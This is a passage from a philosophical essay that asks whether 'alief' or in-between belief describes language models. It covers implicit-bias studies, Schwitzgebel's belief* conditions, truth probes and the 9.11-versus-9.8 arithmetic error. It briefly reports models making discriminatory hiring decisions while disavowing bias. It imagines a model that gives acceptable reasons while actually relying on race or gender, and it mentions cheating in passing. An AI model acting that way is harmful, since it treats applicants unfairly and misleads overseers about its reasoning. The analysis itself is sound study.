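Schwitzgebel wants to replace only some aliefs with in-between beliefs. In a note, he writes that he would not deny that a man trembling on a high glass floor still believes the floor is solid and can support him. The man's behavior departs from that belief only narrowly, and the departure is arguably excused, whereas Juliet and Ben depart from their stated beliefs across a broad range of dispositions.

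Trembling alone doesn't settle whether someone has an in-between belief. Schwitzgebel's third main character, Kaipeng, is a Stoic who sincerely judges that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Unlike the man on the glass, Kaipeng also regrets the deaths of good people, takes steps to avoid his own, and mostly behaves like someone who considers death bad. Schwitzgebel therefore counts him as an in-between case.

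The inferences a person makes are especially important here. Juliet's bias leads her to conclude that a student's essay is weak or that an applicant can't do the job. The man on the glass presumably doesn't conclude that the other visitors are about to die, and he wouldn't advise an insurer to refuse the building a policy.

Gendler's other examples are harder to sort this way because she describes only a small part of what each person does. Reaching once for an absent wallet is a narrow lapse. If Gendler had also planned to pay for dinner with a card from that wallet and told a friend not to bring cash, she would have been more like Ben. The departure in the cyanide study may also be broader than it first seems. If Mandelbaum is right that participants unconsciously reason from the premise that the bottle contains poison, they have some of the inferential dispositions of people who believe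 it does.

Visitors to the Skywalk may differ from one another too. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, discuss the odd sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." They imagine a speaker who has good evidence that the structure is safe but steps back and still expects the glass to give way. That expectation is a judgment about what will happen, so she differs from a full believer in more ways than a visitor who only trembles. If she also plans around that expectation, she starts to look like an in-between believer.

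Gendler would presumably resist this treatment of the ordinary visitor, just as she rejected Price's half-belief as an explanation of the Skywalk. Schwitzgebel can agree with her about that visitor. They disagree about Juliet, who on Gendler's account fully believes in equality. In-between belief could therefore replace alief in cases of broad prejudice without replacing it on the Skywalk. Schwitzgebel doesn't have to accept aliefs there either, since he can describe a man who believes the floor is solid and trembles anyway.

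### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel's clusters include dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise or inner speech, which raises a more general problem we have to deal with before applying this test to a language model. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he concludes that a system without any experience could at best be a borderline believer.

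If language models have no experience, then however a model responds, it has at best an in-between belief about anything, including whether Paris is the capital of France. We would then learn nothing about a model's attitude to a stereotype by calling it "in-between".

Schwitzgebel avoids the problem with the concept of *belief\**, which requires the right behavior and the right transitions between states but no experience. He suggests that a language model has a belief\* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

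1. It consistently affirms P when asked directly.
2. It often affirms P when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P, claims not to know whether P, or denies something that plainly follows from P.
4. When P and its other beliefs\* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly states Q or becomes readier to state it.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence against P.

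Endorsement covers only the first condition. A model is in between having and lacking a belief\* if it clearly meets some of the conditions and clearly fails others. We can check this without deciding whether the model is conscious.

Schwitzgebel thought the models of March 2025 were too often inconsistent to have beliefs\* in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He still thought models were stable enough about Paris to say that they believe\* it is the capital of France. These models are old now, so the examples are weak evidence about current ones.

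The conditions don't specify how much consistency is enough. Schwitzgebel considers this vagueness an advantage, because we credit people with beliefs even though they contradict themselves too. He recommends ascribing a belief\* when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. For most of a nurse's purposes, a nursing assistant robot that goes straight to the second drawer for the pills believes\* that they are there.

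The stock answer to the altered surgeon riddle is probably a narrow lapse by this standard, if the model treats the surgeon as the boy's father in everything else it writes about the scene. In-between belief\* wouldn't describe that case well. It would fit better if a model departed from what it affirms in many contexts, as may happen with social stereotypes.

### Models that reject stereotypes when asked

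The best-known evidence comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They first gave GPT-4 standard tests of bias and found almost no bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to tell, for example, which of two people was at fault, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In earlier research, it had mostly refused to agree with stereotypes such as "women are bad at managing people".

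The researchers then tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In their *word association test*, based on the Implicit Association Test for people, they give a model a list of words and ask it to write one of two names or labels after each. In a test about gender and careers, the labels might be "Julia" and "Ben" and the words might include "wedding" and "office".

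An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the formula for the score. In this example, it is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{home words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1$$

A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means that every pairing goes against it. In a similar test with school subjects, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of the seven humanities subjects and two of the seven sciences, and paired "boy" with the rest. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In a test about race, it paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black", for a score of 1.

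Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, a striking contrast with the models' answers to direct questions. But producing an association is different from accepting a claim. A person who rejects the stereotype might still pair "office" with "Ben" in a word-matching task because they know that pairing is more familiar. Bai and colleagues say they don't necessarily want a model to score zero, since such a model might be unable to recognize stereotypes.

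Their second test is therefore more relevant to belief\*. A model wrote short profiles of two people and then made a decision about them. In one case, it had to suggest which of two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, Julia and Ben, a married couple, should each lead. Models tended to give Ben the management workshop. GPT-4 was also more likely to recommend a black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's.

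The decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but less strongly than the word associations. The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word association prompts. Bai and colleagues attribute the refusals to training meant to make models less biased.

The two kinds of bias were correlated in GPT-4. When it did both tasks in a single prompt, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the word pairings were already in the context when GPT-4 made its decision. It may have given Ben the management workshop partly to stay consistent with having just paired him with "office", so the correlation doesn't show that a common tendency caused both.

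How the researchers posed the decision also mattered. GPT-4 was much less biased when it assessed one person at a time and answered yes or no, approving of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying the humanities 100% of the time. Its unequal treatment was therefore concentrated in comparisons, but that is a large exception because real hiring decisions usually involve comparing candidates.

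People like Juliet can often recognize their bias afterwards, but the evidence on whether models can is mixed. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it mostly failed to detect the bias. But *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT paired a list of words with "Sara" or "John" and then, when asked how it might be wrong, immediately identified the bias. The question suggests there is an error, so this result is weaker evidence than an unprompted correction would be.

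*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post about the research, argues more generally that later training only changes how a model responds to certain kinds of input, so someone who tries enough different prompts can usually find one that brings back the old preferences. The size of the effect depends on which prompts the researchers choose, and there is no agreed standard for choosing them. This is a problem for any claim about how broad a model's bias is. Bai and colleagues made their decision tasks subtle and comparative because they expected such tasks to reveal bias, so the tasks are not a fair sample of what people ask models to do.

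The direct questions and the indirect tests also came from different contexts, so the results don't pass the entry test for a belief-discordant response. This matters less for in-between belief, which concerns a pattern of dispositions across many situations. In this respect, the evidence fits Schwitzgebel's account better than Gendler's.

### What happens in newer models

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test with models from 2024 and 2025. They used the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study and ran each test 50 times, with and without reasoning text. These are the average scores:

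| Models | Without reasoning text | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four families still showed the bias when they answered immediately. Reasoning text reduced it by more than two-thirds in the GPT and Claude families and had no clear effect in the other two. The Claude figures come from one model with reasoning off and on, but the GPT figures come from two models, so something other than reasoning could account for part of the GPT reduction.

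Apsel and Jones also tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups, using neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage", while "restore" often comes before words like "peace". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations in the same way, though it should have if it worked by letting a model override its associations. Perhaps it gives the GPT and Claude models a chance to recognize a test of stereotypes and balance their answers, much as Juliet deliberately reads some students' comments more generously. Balanced answers on such a test wouldn't show whether the models treat job applicants equally when nothing reminds them of bias.

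*Aligned but Blind*, by Sun, Mao and colleagues, offers an explanation for the difference between results on direct and indirect tests. It found that when the context is ambiguous, models trained to follow human values often fail to represent race early in their processing, while models without this training do represent it. The trained models may therefore not treat the word "black" in a list as a racial term, so it may not trigger what they have learned about avoiding racism. The training also made the bias in word associations worse.

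If this is right, some of the word pairings are weak evidence of a divided attitude to race. Someone who pairs "black" with "tragic" could be thinking of funerals. This explanation is less convincing for the hiring decisions, where the model has just described a black candidate and a white one.

### A narrow lapse and a broad split

To find out whether a model is more like Juliet or the man on the glass floor, a tester would need to examine many dispositions related to a single claim. The following table compares two invented models on the claim that women and men are equally good at managing people. In every decision, Julia and Ben are equally qualified.

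| Invented test | Narrow model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms the claim when asked | 99% | 99% |
| Objects when a user denies the claim | 97% | 96% |
| Score on the word association test | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Picks Ben to lead the management workshop | 51% | 84% |
| Rates Ben's work higher when the two reports are identical | 3% | 41% |
| Blames a failed project on the manager's ability, if the manager is Ben | 20% | 18% |
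| Blames the same failure on ability, if the manager is Julia | 21% | 47% |

Both models endorse the claim that women and men are equally good managers, and both have the same biased associations. A researcher who used only direct questions and word lists couldn't tell them apart. But the narrow model departs from the claim only when it has to match words, which the instructions arguably excuse, so it has the belief\*. The split model also makes biased decisions and draws biased conclusions about ability, so it is in between.

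To measure breadth, the tests have to cover different kinds of disposition, and those that involve inferences and judgments should count for more. Just counting the rows in which a model fails isn't enough, because a tester could replace the word association test with ten slightly different word lists, and the narrow model would then seem to have ten departures instead of one. Schwitzgebel also doubts that a single number can describe a case with so many dimensions.

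Bai and colleagues' results suggest that the models of 2023 and 2024 were closer to the split model, because the bias affected decisions as well as word lists. But we don't know how much it affected their inferences, and GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed one person at a time, which is some evidence against that reading. Apsel and Jones tested only associations, so we can't tell from their results which of the two invented models the newer ones resemble.

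### Dispositions or stored representations?

In-between belief describes the split model accurately, but it doesn't explain why the model's dispositions conflict. One model might not represent a decision as involving gender, as Sun and colleagues' results about race might suggest. Another might represent it that way and still favor Ben. If both models gave the same answers, Schwitzgebel would describe them the same way, but a developer would probably need different methods to fix them.

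Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018) that a scientific account should define belief by the underlying structure of the mind. They favor the view that a belief involves a stored mental representation. This view could explain why the skater warns people, skates slowly and shudders, since all of these might come from one representation that the ice is thin. On a purely dispositional account, the belief is just the cluster of dispositions to do these things, so it doesn't cause them.

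Schwitzgebel replies that a definition based on human brains would be too narrow. He imagines an alien that sees plaid dungarees in an online advertisement and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most people to agree that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, however unfamiliar its internal structure is. Also, we ascribe beliefs mainly because we want to know what someone will do, feel and conclude.

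He has no objection to studying what produces the dispositions. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but they are extraverts because of how they are disposed to act and feel. Dispositions can also explain events, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. That explanation is enough for someone packing the glass, but an engineer who wants to make stronger glass needs to understand its structure.

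With language models, researchers have more access to the structure than they do with people. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we should make use of it. A common way to find out what people believe is to offer them bets, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every activation in an open model, and can return it to the same starting state as often as they like. The paper proposes four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like:

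- *Accuracy*: it should usually mark true sentences as true and false ones as false, at least where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and treat a sentence and its negation as opposites.
- *Uniformity*: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
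- *Use*: the model should rely on it to decide what to write, so that altering it changes the output.

Meeting one standard is not enough. Some early truth probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to 40–60% once researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France." A probe can also pick up a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being easy to verify online.

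These standards are stricter than belief\* in one way, because a model could behave perfectly and still lack a representation that meets them. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many theories a believer doesn't need such a representation. They ask for one because a model's behavior gives limited evidence, and because they want to know whether its explanations are honest. In one of their examples, a model interviews job applicants and gives acceptable reasons for its recommendations but actually relies on race or gender.

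*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering their activations along the direction a probe had identified reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence that they meet the standard of use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

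This is good evidence that large models have something belief-like, but it doesn't settle whether they ever have in-between beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein treat each standard as a matter of degree, so a representation can meet some of them well and others poorly. A theory based on representations can therefore have borderline cases too, as Schwitzgebel argued. Moderate coherence might be a sign of such cases, although it could also come from imperfect probes.

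The standards could help explain the split model. A tester could use a truth probe to check how the model represents "Julia is as good a manager as Ben" while it chooses who should lead the workshop. If the probe classified the sentence as true but the model still chose Ben, something other than the represented claim would be guiding the choice, as Gendler would expect. If the reading moved toward "false" during the choice, the shifting view would be more plausible. But testers have to train a probe on settled facts, such as the locations of cities, and they would need strong evidence of uniformity before trusting its reading of a claim about Julia.

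Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reach a similarly divided conclusion about belief in general. They argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. They also mention that models may be so unlike familiar minds that there is no definite answer to whether our concept of belief applies to them. If so, a model would be a borderline case even if it treated Julia and Ben exactly alike.

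## Does the word explain more than a description of the mechanism?

Many critics of alief accept that people tremble on safe glass floors and refuse perfectly good fudge, but don't think we need a new kind of mental state to explain this behavior. If they are right, saying that a model has an alief may only rename a conflict we have already observed in its answers.

An account of how a model works doesn't automatically make psychological words redundant. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) examines the argument that language models merely predict the next token, so we have no reason to talk about what they believe or want, and argues that this is often too hasty. Someone who knows that a model believes\* Paris is the capital of France can predict its answers to hundreds of questions without looking at its weights.

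The paper also distinguishes "shallow" concepts, such as belief and desire, from "deep" ones. Shallow concepts can apply to systems that work in very different ways, while whether a deep concept applies depends more on how the system works. Alief seems fairly deep, because Gendler defines it partly by the associative links between its components. Two models could therefore give identical answers even if only one had an alief.

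### One state or several?

The philosophers Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino argue that explaining all of Gendler's cases takes several kinds of mental state, including belief, desire, imagination and perception. For example, the sight of the drop might explain the fear on the Skywalk, while imagination might explain why Charles shrieks at the slime. They allow that a few cases involve representations in parts of the mind that work below the level of the whole person, but they don't think these are aliefs. They also reject Gendler's argument from hyperopacity. Kwong (2012) similarly argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of the cases.

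Hubbs (2013) argues in *Alief and Explanation* that alief seems necessary because of the traditional belief-desire picture of action. Gendler wants to move beyond this picture, but Hubbs thinks she still works within a generalized version of it. If every action must be explained by a representation, and the person's belief favors a different action, then some other representation seems necessary.

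Hubbs's *Alief and explanation* (2024), as quoted in a blogger's notes, divides Gendler's examples into three groups: those where habit overrides memory, those where appearances override evidence, and those where priming produces predictable behavior. Hubbs thinks that "more mundane additions" to the belief-desire picture can explain them all. In the wallet case, it may be enough to say that Gendler had a habit of putting cash in her wallet, without adding a state that represents the wallet as being in her bag.

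Muller and Bashour (2011), in *Why Alief is Not a Legitimate Psychological Category*, object to how Gendler separates alief from belief. She ties belief to a norm of rationality, then groups together states that mainly share a failure to meet it. Muller and Bashour argue that such a group can't be a psychological category, and that it lumps together things as different as habits and instincts. It is a little like the category of weeds. Gardeners call a plant a weed because it grows where they don't want it, so the label doesn't explain how the plant reproduces.

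This objection is at least as serious for models. The entry test picks out responses that conflict with what a model endorses, so it also defines the category by a failure to meet a norm. The responses that pass might have different causes, such as a memorized riddle, a poorly processed "not" or a learned stereotype. But a category based on a norm can still be worth having if it helps someone decide what to do, as "weed" does for gardeners.

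### How many new states?

Gendler wrote that anyone who wants to keep the concept of belief must "make conceptual room for the notion of alief". Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not: On Multiplying Classes of Belief-like States*, replies that philosophers already have enough categories. People have explicit beliefs, which they are ready to state, and implicit beliefs, which they act on without thinking about them but could report. The philosopher Stephen Stich added *subdoxastic* states, which carry information that the mind uses for a limited purpose and the person can't report, such as the information behind depth perception.

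A person who says the races are equal but has racist reactions might implicitly believe that they are unequal, or a subdoxastic state might produce the reactions. Thompson thinks Gendler needs to show why neither description is good enough. This is difficult because the features that are supposed to distinguish alief from belief come in degrees. Beliefs can also be somewhat automatic, isolated from other beliefs or resistant to evidence. A state that played no part in inference and never changed in response to evidence would clearly differ from a belief, but it would be little more than a reflex.

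Thompson also worries that admitting one new mental state will lead us to admit many more. His example comes from research on children. A puppet puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and another puppet moves it to a basket. Children under four usually say that the first puppet will search the basket, where the chocolate is. But studies that measure where children look suggest that children perhaps as young as 10 months expect the puppet to act on its false belief.

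Alief can't be what these children attribute to a mistaken puppet, because Gendler says that aliefs are insensitive to the difference between appearance and reality. Yet it should be useful here, since she also says that it comes before belief in a child's development. We could invent another state for this case, which Thompson calls "celief", and then another for the next awkward case. He would rather say that the children understand belief. The example is slightly unfair to Gendler, who proposed alief as a state that children have, not as their theory of other minds.

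Three-year-olds are a harder problem for the alief account. They say that the puppet will look in the basket, but their eyes go to the cupboard. Their quick, unspoken response is the more sophisticated one, whereas alief would lead us to expect the opposite.

We could multiply states in models in the same way, giving separate names to the stock answers to altered riddles and the emotion-like states behind cheating, but the names wouldn't by themselves help anyone predict what a model will do.

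### What a real kind would predict

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum borrows a standard for new categories from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On Fodor's account, the members of a natural kind share many scientifically interesting properties besides the ones that define it. For example, chemists define copper by the number of protons in its atoms, but pieces of copper also melt at the same temperature and conduct electricity well.

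Mandelbaum thinks Gendler's examples fail this test because a single component of the alief always explains the behavior. On the Skywalk, the feeling accounts for the fear and the motor response accounts for the urge to step back. A defender of alief would need to find a behavior that the components explain only in combination.

For models, a similar test is whether knowing that an error is alief-like helps us predict anything else about it. Suppose a tester collects 200 wrong answers from a model. In 100 of them, the model affirms a premise that conflicts with its answer when asked in a copy of the context, so we can call those errors alief-like. The tester then reminds the model of the relevant premise and sets each task again. These invented figures show how many errors survive the reminder:

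| Invented errors | Alief-like | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 72 of 90 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unfamiliar wording | 2 of 10 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| All | 74 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

Overall, the alief-like errors are almost twice as likely to survive. But this is only because more of them involve familiar wording. Once we know whether the wording is familiar, the label tells us nothing more. We can measure what it adds by comparing errors with the same cause:

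$$\text{gain} = P(\text{survives} \mid \text{alief-like, cause}) - P(\text{survives} \mid \text{not alief-like, same cause})$$

Here the gain is zero for both kinds of wording, although the raw difference is 36 percentage points. If real errors showed a gain well above zero for many different causes, alief would meet something like Fodor's requirement. Even with no gain, the label could be a convenient shortcut for a tester who can't find out what the model has memorized.

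In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel suggests that when the facts fit more than one system of classification, we can choose between them by their advantages. By this looser standard, "alief" might be worth using if it led developers to run checks they would otherwise skip, even if the responses had no common mechanism. But developers could run the same checks under a plainer name, such as "belief-discordant response".

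### A smaller role for alief

In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2013) takes a position between Gendler and her critics, arguing that aliefs are real but explain fewer cases than Gendler claims. Albahari holds that beliefs and aliefs have different biological functions. A belief tracks how things are and, together with a desire, guides action. An alief speeds up reactions by linking a stimulus to a feeling and a partly prepared movement.

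When Sally is hungry and sees an apple, for example, an alief readies her to grab it. Nothing suggests that the apple is fake, so her belief system doesn't stop her, and she takes a bite almost at once. On the Skywalk, her belief that the floor is safe keeps her there, so the alief shows up only as trembling and hesitation.

This is a reply to Mandelbaum's use of Fodor's test, since faster reactions would be a job for the whole cluster. It also gives Albahari a way to sort the cases:

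1. State the claim P and the claim not-P that the behavior seems to express.
2. Check which of them the person's considered judgments support.
3. If they support P, ask how the person would typically act and feel if they really believed not-P.

If someone who believes P acts and feels as if P were false, Albahari says they also believe not-P. If they mostly act on P, with some hesitation, the cause is probably an alief. A nervous visitor who grins after crossing the Skywalk has an alief, but someone with a phobia who is desperate to get off believes both that it is safe and that it isn't. Albahari thinks contradictory beliefs also explain Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who argues that all races are equally intelligent but shows racial bias in most of her spontaneous reactions. A person who generally treats people equally but is slightly quicker to see a gun after a picture of a black face has a racist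 alief instead.

Albahari treats absent-mindedness differently again. Someone who knows that a bulb has blown still flips the switch on entering the room. A person who thought the bulb worked would do the same, so the third step seems to point to a belief. But the absent-minded person would stop as soon as they noticed, and would happily install a new bulb. Albahari therefore calls the state behind the action an in-between belief.

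By these standards, the stock answer to the altered surgeon riddle is probably not an alief. A model that took the surgeon to be the boy's mother would answer "his mother", as some models do. If they drop the idea as soon as someone questions it, as Claude Sonnet 4 dropped its story about two fathers, they are more like the person at the light switch. A better candidate would be a model that answers "his father" but still gives "mother" a probability of 8%, when that probability would be close to zero without the familiar wording. Counting only wrong answers would not detect this.

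Albahari's account of what aliefs are for is harder to apply to models. An association can't speed up a forward pass, which uses the same layers whatever the answer. It might lead a model to write less reasoning before it answers, but the studies of altered riddles didn't test this.

### Why Llama said that 9.11 is larger

A well-known arithmetic error lets us compare "alief" with detailed accounts of a mechanism. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, often ranked 9.11 above 9.8. That year, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that neurons associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks were active when the model made this mistake. Suppressing neurons of this kind could correct the answer. The association makes some sense, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8.

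A user commenting on the lab's launch letter, *Introducing Transluce*, described fixing a spelling error in much the same way. Llama had said there were no r's in "berry". The user found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then correctly counted two. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that an irrelevant meaning can interfere with a simple task.

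*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives a different account of the decimal error in the same model. The model was wrong every time when the prompt had the form "Q: ... A:", and 95% of the time in its standard chat format. It was always right when the prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:". Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but with settings that make the model pick the most probable token, so repeated runs add little information.

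Sandoval then took the output of the attention heads at layer 10 during a correct run and inserted it into a run that would have gone wrong. This fixed the error, and the reverse swap caused it, which is good evidence that layer 10 matters. The number of attention heads the repair needs is less certain, because the paper gives conflicting accounts. Patterns of activity that registered the question-and-answer format were at least 1.5 times as strong in the failing prompts, and seemed to compete with patterns that represented the size of numbers.

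*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a third explanation, based on how models divide numbers into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". If it compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it will rank 9.11 as larger because 11 is more than 9.

These explanations make different predictions about other numbers, and Sandoval's results for five pairs provide a small test:

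| Pair | "Q: ... A:" format | After the layer 10 swap |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Still wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

If the model only compared the last tokens, it should have got all five pairs wrong. The order of Bible verses would also put 8.12 after 8.7. And if the question-and-answer format were enough to cause the error, the last three pairs should have failed too. Both failures involve the ending ".11", so something specific to that number may matter, but five pairs are too few to tell. A description of a mechanism can therefore be incomplete or wrong, just as a psychological one can, but it has the advantage here that we can see which results count against it.

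### What "the model alieves" would add

Suppose someone says that Llama alieves "9.11, later, bigger". This alief would be belief-discordant only if the model also endorsed something that conflicts with its answer. "Which is bigger?" is already a direct question, so if direct answers show what the model endorses, it endorses the mistake. A tester would need to ask about premises instead, such as whether 9.8 equals 9.80 and whether 80 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths. If the model said yes to both in copies of the failing prompt, its original answer would be a better candidate for belief-discordant alief.

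Evidence from a model's internals can't replace this check. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama 3.1 8B chose the larger number 55% of the time, barely better than chance, but a probe trained on its internal activations identified the larger number 95% of the time.

The model's stated answer is wrong while the information inside it is right, which is the reverse of the conflict alief describes. Similarly, the three-year-olds' gaze was more accurate than what they said. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Yuchi and colleagues trained seven small models on the task, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Training that also rewarded a clearer internal comparison brought it to 95%. So the models could learn to report the comparison,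 and we can explain this improvement without mentioning aliefs.

Plainer words already cover much of what "alief" might say about the decimal error. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, describe habits as associations in memory between a context and a response, which form when people repeat rewarded behavior. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb, such as comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. A learned expectation might be that 9.11 comes after 9.8. Each of these descriptions leads us to expect something different:

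| Description | What we would expect | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | A familiar context brings up a practiced answer | The format matters, but nobody traced the practice |
| Heuristic | The same error with 8.7 and 8.12 | It got that pair right |
| Learned expectation | The same error with 8.7 and 8.12, if it comes from the order of verses | It got that pair right |
| Competing processes | Weakening one process changes the answer | Yes |
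| Alief | The error persists while the model affirms the right premise | Not tested |

Competition between internal processes has the most direct support but is the least specific. A network with billions of weights contains many influences on any answer, so nearly every error could be described as the wrong influence outweighing the right one. Describing an error as competition becomes informative when researchers say which processes compete and what strengthens them, as Sandoval tries to do.

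Calling the decimal error a habit assumes less than calling it an alief, since a habit doesn't require a feeling or a representation of danger, and the word fits about as well. "Alief" would add something if the error persisted after the model had written out the right premise, and if practice fixed it when explanations didn't. These predictions would be useful because suppressing a group of neurons doesn't tell us how the model will respond to an explanation. Until someone tests them, though, "the model alieves that 9.11 is larger" explains the answer no better than "the model tends to say that 9.11 is larger".

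### Bias without a biased state

Alief would explain even less if a model's bias lay in how it processes its inputs, with no state that represents the biased claim. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that biases can work this way. For example, a program might read job applications in alphabetical order and stop once it has found ten good ones. It would favor Adams over Zhang, but nothing in the program would represent people called Adams as better workers.

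Evidence about Zhang's abilities wouldn't correct this program, because it has no opinion of Zhang to revise. We would have to change the order in which it reads instead. Thompson suggests a related point about people, that a response may resist evidence because of the mechanism that operates on a state and not because of the state itself. If so, resistance to evidence is weaker support for alief than it seems.

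Some errors in language models may work this way. Zhou and colleagues found attention heads that promote words associated with a negated word. These heads could make "bird" more likely after "An animal that cannot fly is a" even if the model doesn't represent the claim that birds can't fly. The model does represent birds and flying, so a defender of alief could say that the association between them is enough for alief. But almost any text about birds would meet that standard, including correct answers.

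Testing whether the model uses the false claim as a premise could help distinguish the two possibilities. If it goes on to recommend a low fence for an aviary because birds can't fly, a flaw in choosing one word doesn't fully explain the recommendation. If the error never spreads beyond the word, Johnson's kind of explanation is simpler. Similarly, a model that gives Ben the management workshop might represent men as better managers, or it might have learned to match people to jobs in a way that favors men without representing any such claim.

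### The looser use of "alief"

On AI alignment forums, "alief" often means any gut-level expectation that can exist alongside a contrary belief. Some users connect it with the mind's supposed division into a fast System 1 and a slow System 2, with aliefs guiding quick reactions and beliefs guiding careful reasoning. A researcher who believes that AI will soon transform the economy, but still feels that life will go on as before, might say they don't really alieve it.

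This use avoids most of the objections because it doesn't propose a new kind of state. Mandelbaum calls such a notion of alief *deflated*, meaning that it just names some states we already recognize. The researcher can report the feeling without deciding whether it comes from habit, a half-formed belief or a lack of imagination. This use adds no category for Thompson to object to, and Fodor's test doesn't apply to a word that isn't meant to pick out a natural kind.

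But the looser word also covers cases that need different explanations. If the researcher keeps paying into a pension, they may be sensibly hedging against being wrong. If they also turn down every plan that depends on rapid change, they may be in between believing and not believing their own forecast.

The loose use of "alief" is even less informative for a model, because we can't assume the model has a gut feeling to report. It means only that the model sometimes responds as if a claim it rejects were true. A developer who concludes from the word that retraining will help but a correction in the prompt won't is relying on Gendler's stricter sense and has to answer the objections to it.
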